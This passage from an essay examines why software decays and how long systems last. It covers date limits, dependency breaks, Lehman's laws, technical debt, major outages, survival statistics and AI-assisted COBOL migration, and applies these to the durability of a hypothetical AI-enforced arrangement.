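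2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 248.6 days

A 787 has several of these control units so that the plane can fly safely if one fails. But if the crew had powered them all up at the same moment, they would all have reached the limit together. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables every copy of a system at once, so spare copies don't help.

### The year 2000 and 2038

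The largest repair of this kind concerned dates. Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s stored years as two digits because memory was expensive and few expected their programs to last until 2000. In 2000, a program that subtracted two-digit years would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as −65 instead of 35.

Owners had to find every place where a program handled dates, change it, test it, and check that connected systems still agreed on the format. They could expand the years to four digits, but then had to convert stored records too. A cheaper repair, called windowing, was to treat a range of two-digit years, such as 00 to 19, as 2000 to 2019 and the rest as the 1900s. This only postponed the problem, and *New Scientist* attributed several computer failures in January 2020 to windows that had run out. On some machines that couldn't be repaired, owners set the clock back 28 years, because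 dates in 1972 fell on the same days of the week as in 2000.

The US Commerce Department estimated that repairing year 2000 date errors would cost American governments and businesses about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still argue about whether the money was necessary. Skeptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and also had few serious failures. But those countries depended less on computers and used a lot of commercial software that American suppliers had already repaired. Some failures did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages for several months in 2000 and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Some of the spending was probably wasted, but nobody could have known which repairs were unnecessary without inspecting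 the code.

The year 2000 problem was an unusually easy case for upkeep in one respect. Everyone faced the same known deadline, so managers funded work they would normally have postponed. The episode is therefore weak evidence that owners would respond as well to slower or less visible decay.

A similar limit is coming in 2038. Many systems record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a 32-bit format that can't go above 2,147,483,647. They will reach that number on 19 January 2038, and one second later many of them will treat the date as December 1901. Most modern computers use a 64-bit format, which will not run out for billions of years. Embedded controllers are a bigger worry, because a machine installed in 2026 may well be in use for another twenty years. Software that calculates future dates can fail before then. In May 2006, web servers running AOLserver began to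 crash. Their administrators had set a time limit of a billion seconds to mean "never", which put the end date past the 2038 limit.

### Forty outside components

Most modern programs rely on other people's software for things like encryption, database access and map data. The blog post *source code has a brief and lonely existence* (2020) gives this as one reason most code has a short life, because packages get updated and outside suppliers change or delete the interfaces a program uses.

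Suppose a system uses 40 outside components, and each has a 5% chance in any year of changing in a way that breaks the system. If the components are independent, the chance that none of them does so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.129

Only about 13% of such systems would get through a year without needing a repair, even though each component is quite reliable. The average system would need two repairs a year.

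| Outside components | Chance of one year without a break | Chance of ten years without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 13% | about 1 in 800 million |

The 40-component system would have an even chance of lasting ten years only if each component's yearly chance of a breaking change were below 0.2%.

The 5% figure is illustrative, and independence is a strong assumption. If all 40 components came from one supplier that changed either everything at once or nothing, the system would have a 95% chance of getting through a year without a break. It would still average two breaks a year, but all 40 would happen together, once every twenty years on average, which could be much harder to survive.

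A programmer may be able to fix a break in an afternoon, so the calculation shows how soon a system needs attention, not how long it lasts. The owner can avoid many breaks by keeping old versions of components, but then the system doesn't get fixes for newly found vulnerabilities.

### Programs embedded in the world

Manny Lehman, who studied programming at IBM in the late 1960s, developed the best-known theory of why software has to change. He distinguished S-type programs, which are fixed by a specification, from E-type programs, which are embedded in the world. *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman 1980) reports that maintenance took up about 70% of US spending on software by 1977.

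An S-type program solves a problem that people can state completely in advance, such as finding the square root of a number to ten decimal places. It is finished once it meets its specification, and anyone who wants something different needs a new specification and a new program. An E-type program carries out or supports a human activity, such as paying salaries. Its specification is never complete because the activity keeps changing, partly in response to the program itself. For example, once staff can see their pay online, they start asking to correct it online.

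Lehman also defined an intermediate class, P-type, for programs that address problems like chess, which can be stated exactly but have no practical exact solution. Lehman and Ramil write that these programs also need to evolve once people use them in the real world.

Software for an AI-enforced arrangement would be E-type, because it would have to recognize violations of a rule in a changing society where some people would be trying to avoid detection.

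Lehman formulated his first three laws of software evolution in 1974 from a single case, IBM's operating system OS/360. By 1996 there were eight. The law of continuing change holds that an E-type system must be continually adapted or it becomes less and less satisfactory. The law of increasing complexity holds that changing such a system makes it more complex and harder to change again, unless someone works to prevent this. Lehman (1980) stressed that these are not laws of nature, since programs change only when people change them.

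*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviews four decades of attempts to test the laws. It lists nine sets of results on open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect. All nine supported the law of continuing change and the related law that a system's functionality must keep growing to satisfy users. Eight at least partly contradicted the law of increasing complexity. In the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, average complexity per function fell over time, although this was partly because developers kept adding small, simple functions.

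The evidence for the law of continuing change is weaker than it looks, because researchers mostly measured whether active projects kept changing and growing, which active projects do almost by definition. These studies hardly test the more interesting half of the law, which concerns what happens to a system that people still use but no longer adapt. Herraiz and colleagues even argue that projects that have stopped evolving can't count as E-type, which would make the law true by definition and useless for predicting how fast a neglected system fails.

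The law of increasing complexity is similarly hard to refute, because a system may stay simple only because somebody worked to keep it simple. The laws also don't specify how to measure complexity, so Lehman was able to dispute results that used other measures. The contradictory findings still matter for durability, because if complexity always rose, every long-lived system would eventually become impossible to maintain, however much its owner spent.

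Commercial pressure may explain why complexity rises in some systems. A 1988 thesis by Pirzada, which Herraiz and colleagues describe, compared versions of the Unix operating system from a research laboratory, a university and a commercial support group. Only the commercial version slowed down in the way Lehman's laws predicted, and Pirzada blamed commercial pressure. Most legacy systems in banks and governments have probably faced similar pressure, so the Linux results may be too optimistic for them.

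### How repairs make later repairs harder

Parnas names two causes of software aging. One is the owner's failure to update a program as needs change. The other, which he calls "ignorant surgery", is damage from the updates themselves. A program's designer usually has a simple concept in mind, and someone who knows that concept can tell where a change belongs. A later programmer who doesn't know it makes the change somewhere else, and anyone who wants to understand the program then has to learn both the original concept and the exception. After many such changes, Parnas writes, even the original designers no longer understand the program.

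Suppose a payroll program calculates overtime in one place. A programmer who needs a special rate for nurses copies the calculation into the nurses' section and edits it there. The program works, but when overtime law changes, the next programmer has to update both copies and may know about only one.

Repairs can add errors as well as complexity. Parnas mentions early systems in which each correction introduced more than one new error on average. If a program has 100 errors and each repair introduces an average of 0.3 new ones, fixing everything, including the new errors, takes 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 143 repairs. At 0.9 new errors per repair, it takes 1,000. At 1 or more, the work never ends, and owners do better to leave the remaining errors alone. Parnas had heard of products with more than 2,000 known, unrepaired errors.

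Eick and colleagues tested these ideas on the telephone switch. Its software had roughly 100 million lines of code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. They had records of every change over about 15 years and analyzed one subsystem in detail. They use "code decay" narrowly, to mean that code is harder to change than it should be, not that the system is losing its function.

The share of changes that affected more than one file rose from under 2% in 1989 to over 5% in 1996. That suggests decay, because programmers can make most changes to well-organized code in one place. Developers increasingly had to change parts of the subsystem together that they could once change separately. Some of this may be because the subsystem grew. The organization had also begun assigning each developer a feature instead of a part of the code, which could spread changes over more files even if the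 code was in good condition.

Eick and colleagues also found that large, recent changes were the best predictor of future faults. In one of their models, code a year older than otherwise similar code had about two-thirds as many faults. But programmers may leave code alone because it works, so age may not be what makes it reliable.

Eick and colleagues found no "dramatic, widespread decay". After 15 years the switch was a successful product, and its developers could still add features. The switch had a very large staff, so the study shows that decay can be slow when upkeep is generous, but it is much weaker evidence about a system with two part-time programmers.

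Programmers usually discuss this problem in terms of technical debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a program for managing short-term investments. Shipping a first version of code is like borrowing money, because the team gets something useful sooner and can repay the loan by rewriting the code once it understands the problem better. If the team doesn't rewrite it, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt" (quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*).

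In a later account, C2 Wiki's *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham describes the debt as a mismatch between the program and what the team now understands about its subject. A team can therefore run up debt while doing careful work, simply by learning, though people often use the term for sloppy work. *Managing Technical Debt* notes that the concept now extends well beyond first versions. In its broad sense, technical debt is the extra work that future changes require because of earlier shortcuts or a design that no longer fits.

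Suppose a shortcut saves ten days of work now and adds half a day to every later change. After 20 changes the saving is gone. A tax program that needs 50 changes a year loses it within five months, while a program that nobody ever changes keeps it forever. Unlike interest on a bank loan, which builds up over time, the extra work from technical debt arises only when someone has to change the code. An old program with terrible code can therefore run cheaply for decades and become extremely expensive the first time a new law requires changing it.

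### When the people who understand it leave

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the most important part of a program is the "theory" its programmers build up of how it relates to the activity it supports. Someone who has the theory can explain why each part of the program is the way it is and how best to fit in a new requirement. Naur thought that people could not fully write this knowledge down, in the code or elsewhere, because it depends on recognizing similarities between situations.

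His main evidence is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. One group wrote it, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group was motivated and had the full code, extensive documentation and access to the first group. Even so, in several important cases it proposed additions that would have ruined the design, even though the existing structure already offered a simple solution and the documentation discussed that structure at length. The first group spotted these mistakes at once. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

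Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone needs a change that nobody can make intelligently. On this view, a legacy system could be dead for years before its owner noticed. Naur calls reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible" and recommends writing a new one.

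Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" goes too far in claiming that nobody can recover the original programmers' understanding of a program, which he calls its theory, from code and documents alone. His evidence is a couple of cases from his own and colleagues' experience. It shows that programmers who took over a program worked badly without help, but not that recovery is impossible. The newsletter writer codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, replies that the code itself passes on part of the theory, though much else remains in unwritten habits. NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft shows how much old documents can help. It stopped sending readable data in November 2023 because a memory chip had failed. Engineers, few of whom had worked on the original 1970s design, studied decades-old documents, worked out how to move the affected code to other parts of the memory, and were receiving readable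 data again in April 2024. They had an advantage, however, because NASA had kept a team on the mission continuously since launch.

Knowledge of a program can be concentrated in very few people. *source code has a brief and lonely existence* cites studies of two large programs, Evolution and Apache, in which about 60% of the functions had each been modified by only one author. If that author leaves, nobody who remains has ever changed those functions.

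People can be too quick to blame the loss of specialists when an old system fails. In April 2020, unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's systems, and the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. The historian Mar Hicks later argued in *Built to Last* (2020) that the COBOL programs had kept working, and that the failures came from the website where people filed their claims, which used Java, a much newer language.

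### Failures that upkeep causes

Every change to a running system can break it. If an owner makes 500 changes a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage in a year is about 39%.

On 11 January 2023 the FAA stopped all departures in the United States for about an hour and a half, its first nationwide stop since September 2001. The system that sends pilots notices about hazards such as closed runways had failed, disrupting more than 11,000 flights. The FAA found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting the synchronization between the main database and a backup. The work affected both, so the backup gave no protection. The FAA then required at least two people to be present during maintenance of the system and delayed changes to one of the backups by an hour, so that an error in the main database would not spread there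 immediately.

The outages at Newark, one of New York's main airports, had more mixed causes. In July 2024 the FAA moved the controllers who handle Newark's approaching and departing traffic from Long Island to Philadelphia, because it couldn't find enough staff in New York. The radar data still came through New York, so it had to travel to Philadelphia over telecommunications lines, some of them old copper. On 28 April 2025 the controllers lost radar and radio contact for up to 90 seconds. Another short outage followed on 9 May, and on 11 May the FAA held flights for about 45 minutes because of a further problem. Several controllers took leave for trauma, and airlines canceled hundreds of flights. Old wiring was part of the cause, as the decay account would predict. But the wiring mattered so much because the FAA had made the system depend on it when adapting to a staff shortage. The FAA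 responded with new fiber-optic lines and a temporary backup system in Philadelphia.

The most damaging recent case involved software meant for upkeep. CrowdStrike sells a security program that detects attacks on its customers' computers, and the company frequently sends out new detection rules because attackers keep changing their methods. On 19 July 2024 it released a file of rules that relied on 21 pieces of input, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. Many crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to repair a large number by hand. The crashes affected airlines, hospitals and banks, among others.

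This was a common-mode failure on a huge scale. A hospital with two identical servers lost both if they ran the same program and received the same update. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, so that a bad one should reach only some computers before the company notices. However, the computers that get new rules last are exposed to new attacks for longer.

Leaving software unchanged also carries risks, and they are small only in special conditions. The hospitals that WannaCry disrupted had failed to install a patch, and computers without CrowdStrike's latest rules would have been more vulnerable to attack. An owner has to choose between these risks and the risks of changing the system.

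### Software that runs for decades unchanged

Isolating a computer removes many of the reasons to change its software. A computer with no outside connections doesn't need new certificates, remote attackers can't reach it, and no other system can break it by changing a message format. The US Air Force ran a system for passing messages to its nuclear forces on IBM Series/1 computers from the 1970s, with 8-inch floppy disks, and its staff regarded the lack of an internet connection as an advantage. The Air Force finished replacing the disks with modern storage in 2019. Even this system needed a lot of upkeep, because technicians had to repair its circuit boards by hand when they could no longer buy new parts.

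Software is also easier to keep working when its task stays the same. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, a Commodore Amiga home computer from the 1980s was still controlling the heating and cooling of 19 public schools in 2015, according to the local television station WOOD. Its job had hardly changed in three decades because it only had to switch boilers and fans on and off. The programmer, who had written the software as a high school student, still lived nearby and came to help when it went wrong. In Naur's terms the program was alive, but that depended on him staying in the area.

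The typesetting program TeX comes close to Lehman's S-type. Donald Knuth, who wrote it, stopped adding features in 1990 and has since only corrected errors. Mathematicians still use it heavily, and they can do so because volunteers keep writing and updating programs around it that handle modern fonts, languages and file formats.

Owners can also keep an old program running through emulation, which means imitating its original computer in software. An emulator carries out each of the old computer's instructions on a new one, so the program runs unchanged. When IBM introduced its System/360 computers in 1964, it offered emulation of its older 1401 so that customers could keep their existing programs. Hobbyists use emulators too. In a comment on the blog post *Does code rot over time?*, a reader describes recovering his games from cassette tapes more than 40 years after he wrote them and running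 them on an emulator.

Emulation greatly reduces upkeep, because one team can maintain an emulator for thousands of old programs, and the design of the machine it reproduces will never change again. Some upkeep remains, because the emulator is itself a program that needs a working computer and operating system. Emulation also solves only the hardware problem. An emulated payroll program still applies the old overtime law and still contains its old security flaws and date limits.

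An AI-enforced arrangement could use some of these methods. Its designers might freeze the part that decides on penalties and let other people maintain the sensors and databases that supply it with information. But those maintainers would then have a lot of control over the result. Owners kept unrepaired programs working by setting their computers' clocks back 28 years, which gave the programs a false date. Similarly, whoever supplies a frozen enforcement program with its records could change whom it punishes without editing its code.

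## Whether software becomes harder to remove as it ages

A system's hazard rate, or chance of ending soon, should fall with age if old systems become entrenched and rise if they decay. But a group's hazard rate can fall even if no system in it has become harder to remove.

### Falling, constant and rising hazards

Statisticians often describe lifetimes with the Weibull distribution. Its hazard rate at age t is

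h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

The scale λ stretches or shrinks all lifetimes by the same factor, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes with age. At k = 1 the hazard is 1/λ at every age, so a 50-year-old system is as likely to end next year as a new one. The hazard falls with age when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. Each doubling of age multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), which is about 0.7 when k = 0.5 and 2 when k = 2.

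For systems with a median life of ten years, these are the chances of ending within the next ten years:

| Age now | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 25% | 50% | 88% |
| 20 years | 20% | 50% | 97% |
| 40 years | 15% | 50% | 99.8% |

With k = 2 and a typical life of ten years, only about one system in 65,000 would reach the age of 40. GAO's 2025 inventory contains five systems more than 50 years old, so a steeply rising hazard is implausible for government systems unless their typical life is much longer than ten years.

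A Weibull hazard can't fall and later rise. Human mortality does both, falling after infancy and rising in old age, so no single value of k fits a whole lifetime. Finding k below 1 for software, which means a falling hazard, therefore doesn't rule out a later rise, especially if the data include few old systems.

### Lines of code

The most plentiful evidence is about single lines of code, because programmers record every change they make. Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia (2021), in *Software evolution*, tracked 89 open-source projects, most with more than ten years of history. They analyzed 3.3 billion events in which a line, or a smaller element such as a name or a number, appeared or disappeared. They counted a line as dead when a programmer deleted it or changed anything in it except the spacing.

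In the average project, about 30% of the lines were still in the code when the records ended, so their full lifetimes were unknown. Spinellis and colleagues therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts such a line among those at risk until it was last observed and then leaves it out. The median life of a line was about 2.4 years in the typical project, and the middle half of the projects ranged from 1.5 to 4.3 years.

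They then fitted a Weibull distribution to each project. The shape parameter k was below 1 in all 89, with a median of 0.52. At the median, a ten-year-old line has about a third of the hazard of a one-year-old line.

Spinellis and colleagues offer two explanations. Old lines may have proved their worth, or they may have gained a "don't touch" status because developers are wary of changing code that works. Two of their other results fit the second explanation. More experienced developers tended to remove older lines, and in 81 of the 89 projects, lines removed by their own author had a shorter median life than lines removed by somebody else. Removing old code may therefore take knowledge that few people have. But programmers also revise their own work most heavily just after writing it, which would shorten the median life of lines removed by their own author even if nobody were afraid of old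 code.

Estimates of how long code lasts depend heavily on what counts as the death of a line. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, studied 32.5 million lines from 120 projects written in TypeScript, a language used mainly for web applications. When he followed each line through edits and moves until it was deleted, half the lines were gone within 3.0 years. When he also counted a moved or rewritten line as dead, half were gone within 1.3 years. Programmers tend to rewrite some lines, such as lists of imported components, very early. Counting those edits as deaths therefore adds false deaths mostly at young ages, which probably exaggerates how steeply the hazard falls. Spinellis and colleagues partly guarded against this by also tracking elements smaller than a line, and found a falling hazard in all but two projects.

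Most lines disappear in groups. Of the lines that disappeared in Gurov's data, 45% went when their whole file was removed, and another 19% went in edits that deleted more than a hundred lines of a file. The lines went because someone had dropped a feature or a module. His models could barely predict which lines within a project would disappear.

Gurov also estimated a baseline hazard for each project, and the project at the 90th percentile removed lines 12.5 times as fast as the one at the 10th. Fast-removing projects delete their lines sooner, so the older a surviving line is, the more likely it is to belong to a project that removes lines slowly. Gurov found that this effect explains some, but not all, of the age-related changes in his models.

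Spinellis and colleagues fitted each project separately, so the falling removal rates they found can't come from mixing projects. But a mixture within each project could still explain them, since developers soon drop some code, such as experimental features, and keep other code, such as core routines.

An error in Gurov's earlier analysis shows how easily code can seem to become harder to remove with age when it doesn't. His program kept counting rewritten lines as deletable for an average of 1,081 days after the original versions were gone. Because the originals could no longer be deleted, they looked like survivors, and lines containing more code seemed to become safer with age. After he corrected the error, their advantage faded with age.

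A program can also outlast most of its lines of code. *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (2016) found that 40% of the lines in Git, the program that many developers use to record their changes, were still present after ten years. A constant rate of loss fitted to the same data gave a half-life of about six years, which would leave only 31%, so older lines lasted better than that rate predicts. Git stayed in use the whole time, and its lines disappeared because people were maintaining it. We therefore can't tell how hard a system is to remove from how long its lines last.

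### Whole systems and products

Data on the lifetimes of whole systems are much harder to find. One of the few surveys is *Software lifetime and its evolution process over generations* (Tamai and Torimitsu, 1992), which used questionnaires to ask the information systems divisions of Japanese companies with mainframes how long their systems lasted and why they replaced them.

In *source code has a brief and lonely existence*, Derek Jones fitted a constant yearly survival rate to the data on 95 systems. His best estimate was 88%, which gives a half-life of 5.4 years. Small changes in the rate change the half-life considerably: 86% would give 4.6 years and 90% would give 6.6.

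In a later comparison, Jones estimated a half-life of 4.1 years for 134 discontinued Google services and 7.1 years for mainframe software. The mainframe data appear to come from the same Japanese survey, although he elsewhere describes them as IBM data, so they aren't separate evidence. He suggests that mainframe software lasted longer because its market was more mature. The Shape of Code's *Half-life of Microsoft products is 7 years* (2025) adds data on 141 discontinued Microsoft products.

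Jones points out that all three datasets include only products that have ended. If a company closes 10 of its 100 products within five years and keeps the other 90 for decades, a list of the closures gives an average life of less than five years. Such a list can also create a false rise in the hazard, because every product on it has to end by the greatest age on the list. The sharper decline after 22 years in the Microsoft data may be due entirely to this effect or, as Jones suspects, to the small amount of data from before 2005.

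*Predicting Google closures* avoids this problem by including products that were still alive. Of 350 Google products, 123 had closed or were due to close by 2013. The estimated median life was 7.7 years, compared with an average of 4.0 years in a newspaper's list of 39 dead products. Closures became rarer after about five and a half years, but this may reflect when the products launched rather than their age. Products that old dated from before about 2005, when Google launched far fewer products and may have treated them differently. Products from that period had about a third of the closure hazard of later ones after adjustment for several other features, although the estimate was uncertain.

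Many of the closures also had little to do with age. Larry Page became Google's chief executive in April 2011 and announced that the company would concentrate on fewer products. A wave of closures followed in late 2011 and 2012.

Researchers usually count an open-source project as dead when programmers stop changing it, though people may keep using the software for years. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,066 popular projects over nearly 13 years. Projects with more than 20 contributors had about a 60% chance of still being active at the end, compared with about 20% for smaller teams. Part of this gap exists because projects that last longer have more time to attract contributors.

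The Shape of Code's *Half-life of Open source research software projects* (2025) analyzes data that Thakur and colleagues collected on 14,418 scientific projects. The half-life was just over two years for code that accompanied a publication, about 4.5 years for code specific to one field, and around six years for shared infrastructure. After the first year, a constant hazard described each category fairly well, so projects of the same kind didn't become noticeably safer with age. This is some of the better evidence against hardening, but it comes from research software, which seldom has as many dependents as a tax system.

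### Why old software seems so common

Half-lives of four to eight years surprise many programmers. One commenter on *source code has a brief and lonely existence*, who had worked in corporate computing for 40 years, wrote that the lifespan of his company's code is "measured in decades". Another objected that Google is known for ruthlessly closing unsuccessful projects. Jones conceded that his data depend on what companies and researchers make available, but said he knew of many banking systems that had lasted only a year or two or had never gone live.

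Both sides can be right. Suppose a company builds ten systems a year, nine of which last two years and one of which lasts 40. After 40 years, it will have 18 short-lived systems and 40 long-lived ones in use at any time. Long-lived systems make up 10% of what the company builds but 69% of what its programmers see. An inventory of systems in use overrepresents long-lived systems in the same way.

### The ten federal systems from 2019

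GAO's follow-up on the ten critical systems it listed in June 2019 gives a rough idea of how fast owners remove old systems and whether age affects the speed.

| Agency | Age in 2019 | Modernization status in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 8–11 years | No completion date |
| Defense | 14 years | Completed in fiscal year 2020 |
| Small Business Administration | 17 years | Completed in April 2023 |
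| Interior | 18 years | Planned for August 2027 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 34 years | Completed in September 2024 |
| Transportation | 35 years | Planned for 2026 |
| Social Security Administration | 45 years | At least two more years |
| Education | 46 years | Planned for September 2025 |
| Health and Human Services | 50 years | Planned for fiscal year 2035 |
| Treasury | 51 years | Planned for 2028 |

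The agencies finished three of the ten systems in five years and eight months, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 6% a year, or a half-life of about 11 years. All three were among the five youngest systems, as one would expect if systems become harder to remove with age.

Ten systems are far too few to establish that software becomes harder to remove as it ages. If age made no difference, there would still be a one-in-twelve chance that all three completions fell among the five youngest systems. Even if the ten were a random sample, three completions would be compatible with any half-life from under 4 years to nearly 60. The age pattern would also mostly disappear if the agencies kept to their plans, because by the end of 2028 they would have finished four of the five youngest systems and at least three of the five oldest.

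The sample wasn't random either, since GAO picked the worst cases. A young system probably had to have some other serious problem to make the list, so it differs from a 50-year-old one in more than age. Being on the list may also have sped up modernization, since GAO recommended that eight agencies write modernization plans, and all eight had done so by April 2024. Finally, an agency that completed a modernization may still have kept some of the old software.

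GAO chose these ten from 65 systems that agencies had nominated. By February 2025, the agencies had completed work on 28 of the 65. At a constant rate, that is about 9.5% of the remaining systems a year, or a half-life of about seven years. The larger sample gives a better estimate of speed, but all of its systems had already been singled out for replacement, and a system that satisfies its owner could last much longer.

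### How a group's hazard can fall by itself

Imagine 1,000 systems that are easy to remove and 1,000 that are hard to remove. The easy ones have a hazard rate of 20% a year and the hard ones have a rate of 2%, and neither rate ever changes. If these rates act continuously, the hazard of the whole group at age t is

h(t) = (0.20e^(−0.20t) + 0.02e^(−0.02t)) / (e^(−0.20t) + e^(−0.02t))

| Age | Easy systems left | Hard systems left | Hazard of the group |
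|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11% |
| 10 years | 135 | 819 | 4.6% |
| 20 years | 18 | 670 | 2.5% |
| 40 years | 0 | 449 | 2.0% |

The group's hazard falls by more than three-quarters in 20 years because the systems that are easy to remove leave first, even though no individual system has become harder to remove. This sorting happens in any group whose members differ in ways that affect how long they last. The tenfold difference in the example is smaller than the one Gurov found between projects.

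Sorting can even hide a rise in every system's hazard. If each system's hazard grew by about 3% a year, for example because old parts were getting scarcer, it would be 82% higher at age 20 than when the system was new. The group's hazard would still fall from 11% to 3.9% over those 20 years, then rise to about 6.6% at age 40. An analyst with data on few systems older than 20 would see only the fall and might conclude that the systems were becoming harder to remove.

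Lifetimes alone usually can't separate sorting from hardening, because each system ends only once. The figures in the table could equally have come from 2,000 identical systems that all hardened at the same pace. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as repeated estimates of the cost of replacing the same system.

### Hardening against the pressure to replace

Software could plausibly really become harder to remove as it ages, because new connections and lost knowledge both make it harder to replace. Eick and colleagues' study of a telephone switch provides some direct evidence, but they measured how hard its software was to modify, not how hard it would have been to retire.

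Swanson and Dans (2000), in *System Life Expectancy and the Maintenance Effort*, found that larger systems had longer remaining life expectancies, contrary to what earlier researchers had advised. Most systems grow as people add functions, so they could become harder to remove as they age. But large systems may be large because they do work that an organization can't do without. They would then have been hard to remove from the start, and would still be around because of sorting, in which the systems that are easier to remove are retired first.

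A history of failed replacements is similarly ambiguous. According to GAO, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has made four attempts since 2001 to modernize its health record system. It abandoned the first three because of concerns about planning, cost and delays. The fourth began in 2017 and had reached six sites by the end of 2024. The system may have become harder to replace with each failure, or it may have been about as hard to replace in 2001 as it is now.

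Rising upkeep costs, by contrast, give owners a reason to replace aging software. *An economic model to estimate software rewriting and replacement* (1996) assumes that each repair takes more effort as a system ages, until a new system becomes cheaper than continued repairs. The chance that a system still in use is replaced would then rise late in its life. But the model calculates when owners should replace their software, and owners who would be badly harmed by a failed switch may wait much longer.

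Whether replacement becomes more attractive as a system ages depends on how fast upkeep and switching costs each grow. The owner in the earlier example pays £20 million a year to run the old system and would pay £12 million a year to run a new one, plus an expected £160 million to switch. If the old system's running cost rises 3% a year, the yearly saving from switching grows from £8 million to about £14.9 million in ten years. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent saving of that size is worth £298 million. The expected cost of switching would have to rise by more than about 6.4% a year over the same period to keep replacement unattractive. In this example, that is about twice as fast as upkeep costs grow, because the saving is a fairly small difference between two large costs and grows faster than either.

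Even when pressure leads owners to replace old systems, the removal rate may take a long time to rise. GAO found that the FAA's air traffic control investments can take more than 12 years on average to complete once the agency has planned them. If an owner decides to replace a system when it is 40, the system may still be running at 52, and until then it looks like another example of entrenchment.

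Sorting is the best supported of the three effects, because it follows from differences that several of these studies found between systems. Hardening probably happens to some heavily connected systems, but nobody seems to have measured it separately from sorting in a large group of them. Late pressure to replace is about as plausible as hardening, but the available data include too few systems over 30 years old to show how strong it is. A falling hazard on its own is therefore poor evidence that a system becomes harder to remove as it ages.

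Someone who only wants to predict how long an old system will last can often ignore the cause. In the example with easy and hard systems, a system that has lasted 20 years has a 97% chance of being a hard one, so its owner should expect it to stay for a long time. The same reasoning would apply to an AI-enforced arrangement that had survived 20 years, if its designers had made it either easy or hard to remove and observers couldn't tell which.

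The cause matters much more to people who want to keep the option of ending such an arrangement. If sorting is the main effect, a government that waits 20 years will find the arrangement about as hard to remove as it was at the start. If the arrangement hardens as courts, payment systems and police forces come to rely on it, each year of delay makes removal harder. A treaty clause that allows members to reconsider the arrangement only after 20 years would then protect that option much less than one that requires them to test a replacement every few years.

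## How AI coding tools change the cost of replacement and upkeep

Testing a replacement every few years would be expensive with the methods that banks and tax agencies have used so far. AI coding tools could make these tests much cheaper, and full replacement cheaper too. But they could also cut the cost of maintaining an old system, which would help it last longer.

Investors reacted to the first possibility on 23 February 2026. That day Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in a post about COBOL that old systems had stayed in place because understanding the code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI could shorten a modernization from years to quarters. Shares in IBM, which sells the mainframes that run much of this code, fell by about 13%. In *I Built a COBOL Migration Tool That Outputs 6 Languages*, the developer mecanik1337 (2026) puts the week's loss at $40 billion, but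 gives no source and sells a competing converter.

The fall is evidence of what investors feared, but it is weak evidence of what the tools could do. Since 2023, IBM had been promoting its own AI tool for turning COBOL into Java.

### Reading old code and recovering its rules

AI probably helps most at the start of a migration, when the owner has to find out what the old system does. A language model can explain a program in plain English, list the rules it applies and trace which programs call which others. GitHub's *How GitHub Copilot and AI agents are saving legacy systems* describes a framework in which one AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) reads the COBOL files, another traces the calls between programs, and a third draws a map of the system. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that its in-house tool had worked through nine million lines of old code and saved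 its developers 280,000 hours. The tool mainly wrote specifications, which developers then used to write the new code.

However, the code doesn't show who depends on it. In the earlier example of a nightly file sorted by account number, an AI tool could easily detect the sorting, but it would need to see another company's code to find that the company's fraud checks rely on it. The tool also can't always distinguish a rule from a mistake. If a benefits program pays one group a day late, the cause might be a bug from 1987 or a court settlement, and somebody at the agency has to find out which.

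Naur thought that nobody could revive a program from its documentation alone. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (Mistral, 2026) describes a case that looks like a counterexample. Mistral, a French AI company, helped a European energy operator move 40,000 lines of Fortran 77, a language standard from the 1970s, to C++. The program simulates underground reservoirs and had no test suite or central documentation. If the account is accurate, much of the knowledge the operator needed was still in the code. But Mistral sells this service, and a simulator is a favorable case because physics limits what the right answer can be, which isn't true of software that applies pension rules set by a legislature.

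### Translating the code

Software that translates COBOL is decades old. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist at IBM Research, told Fortune (2023) that the older translators turned "spaghetti Cobol into spaghetti Java", leaving the new code as tangled as the old. Language models can reorganize the code as they translate it, but they are less predictable than converters that follow fixed rules. A fixed-rule converter makes the same mistake everywhere, so testers who find it once can correct every instance, whereas a language model may translate one passage correctly and get a nearly identical one wrong.

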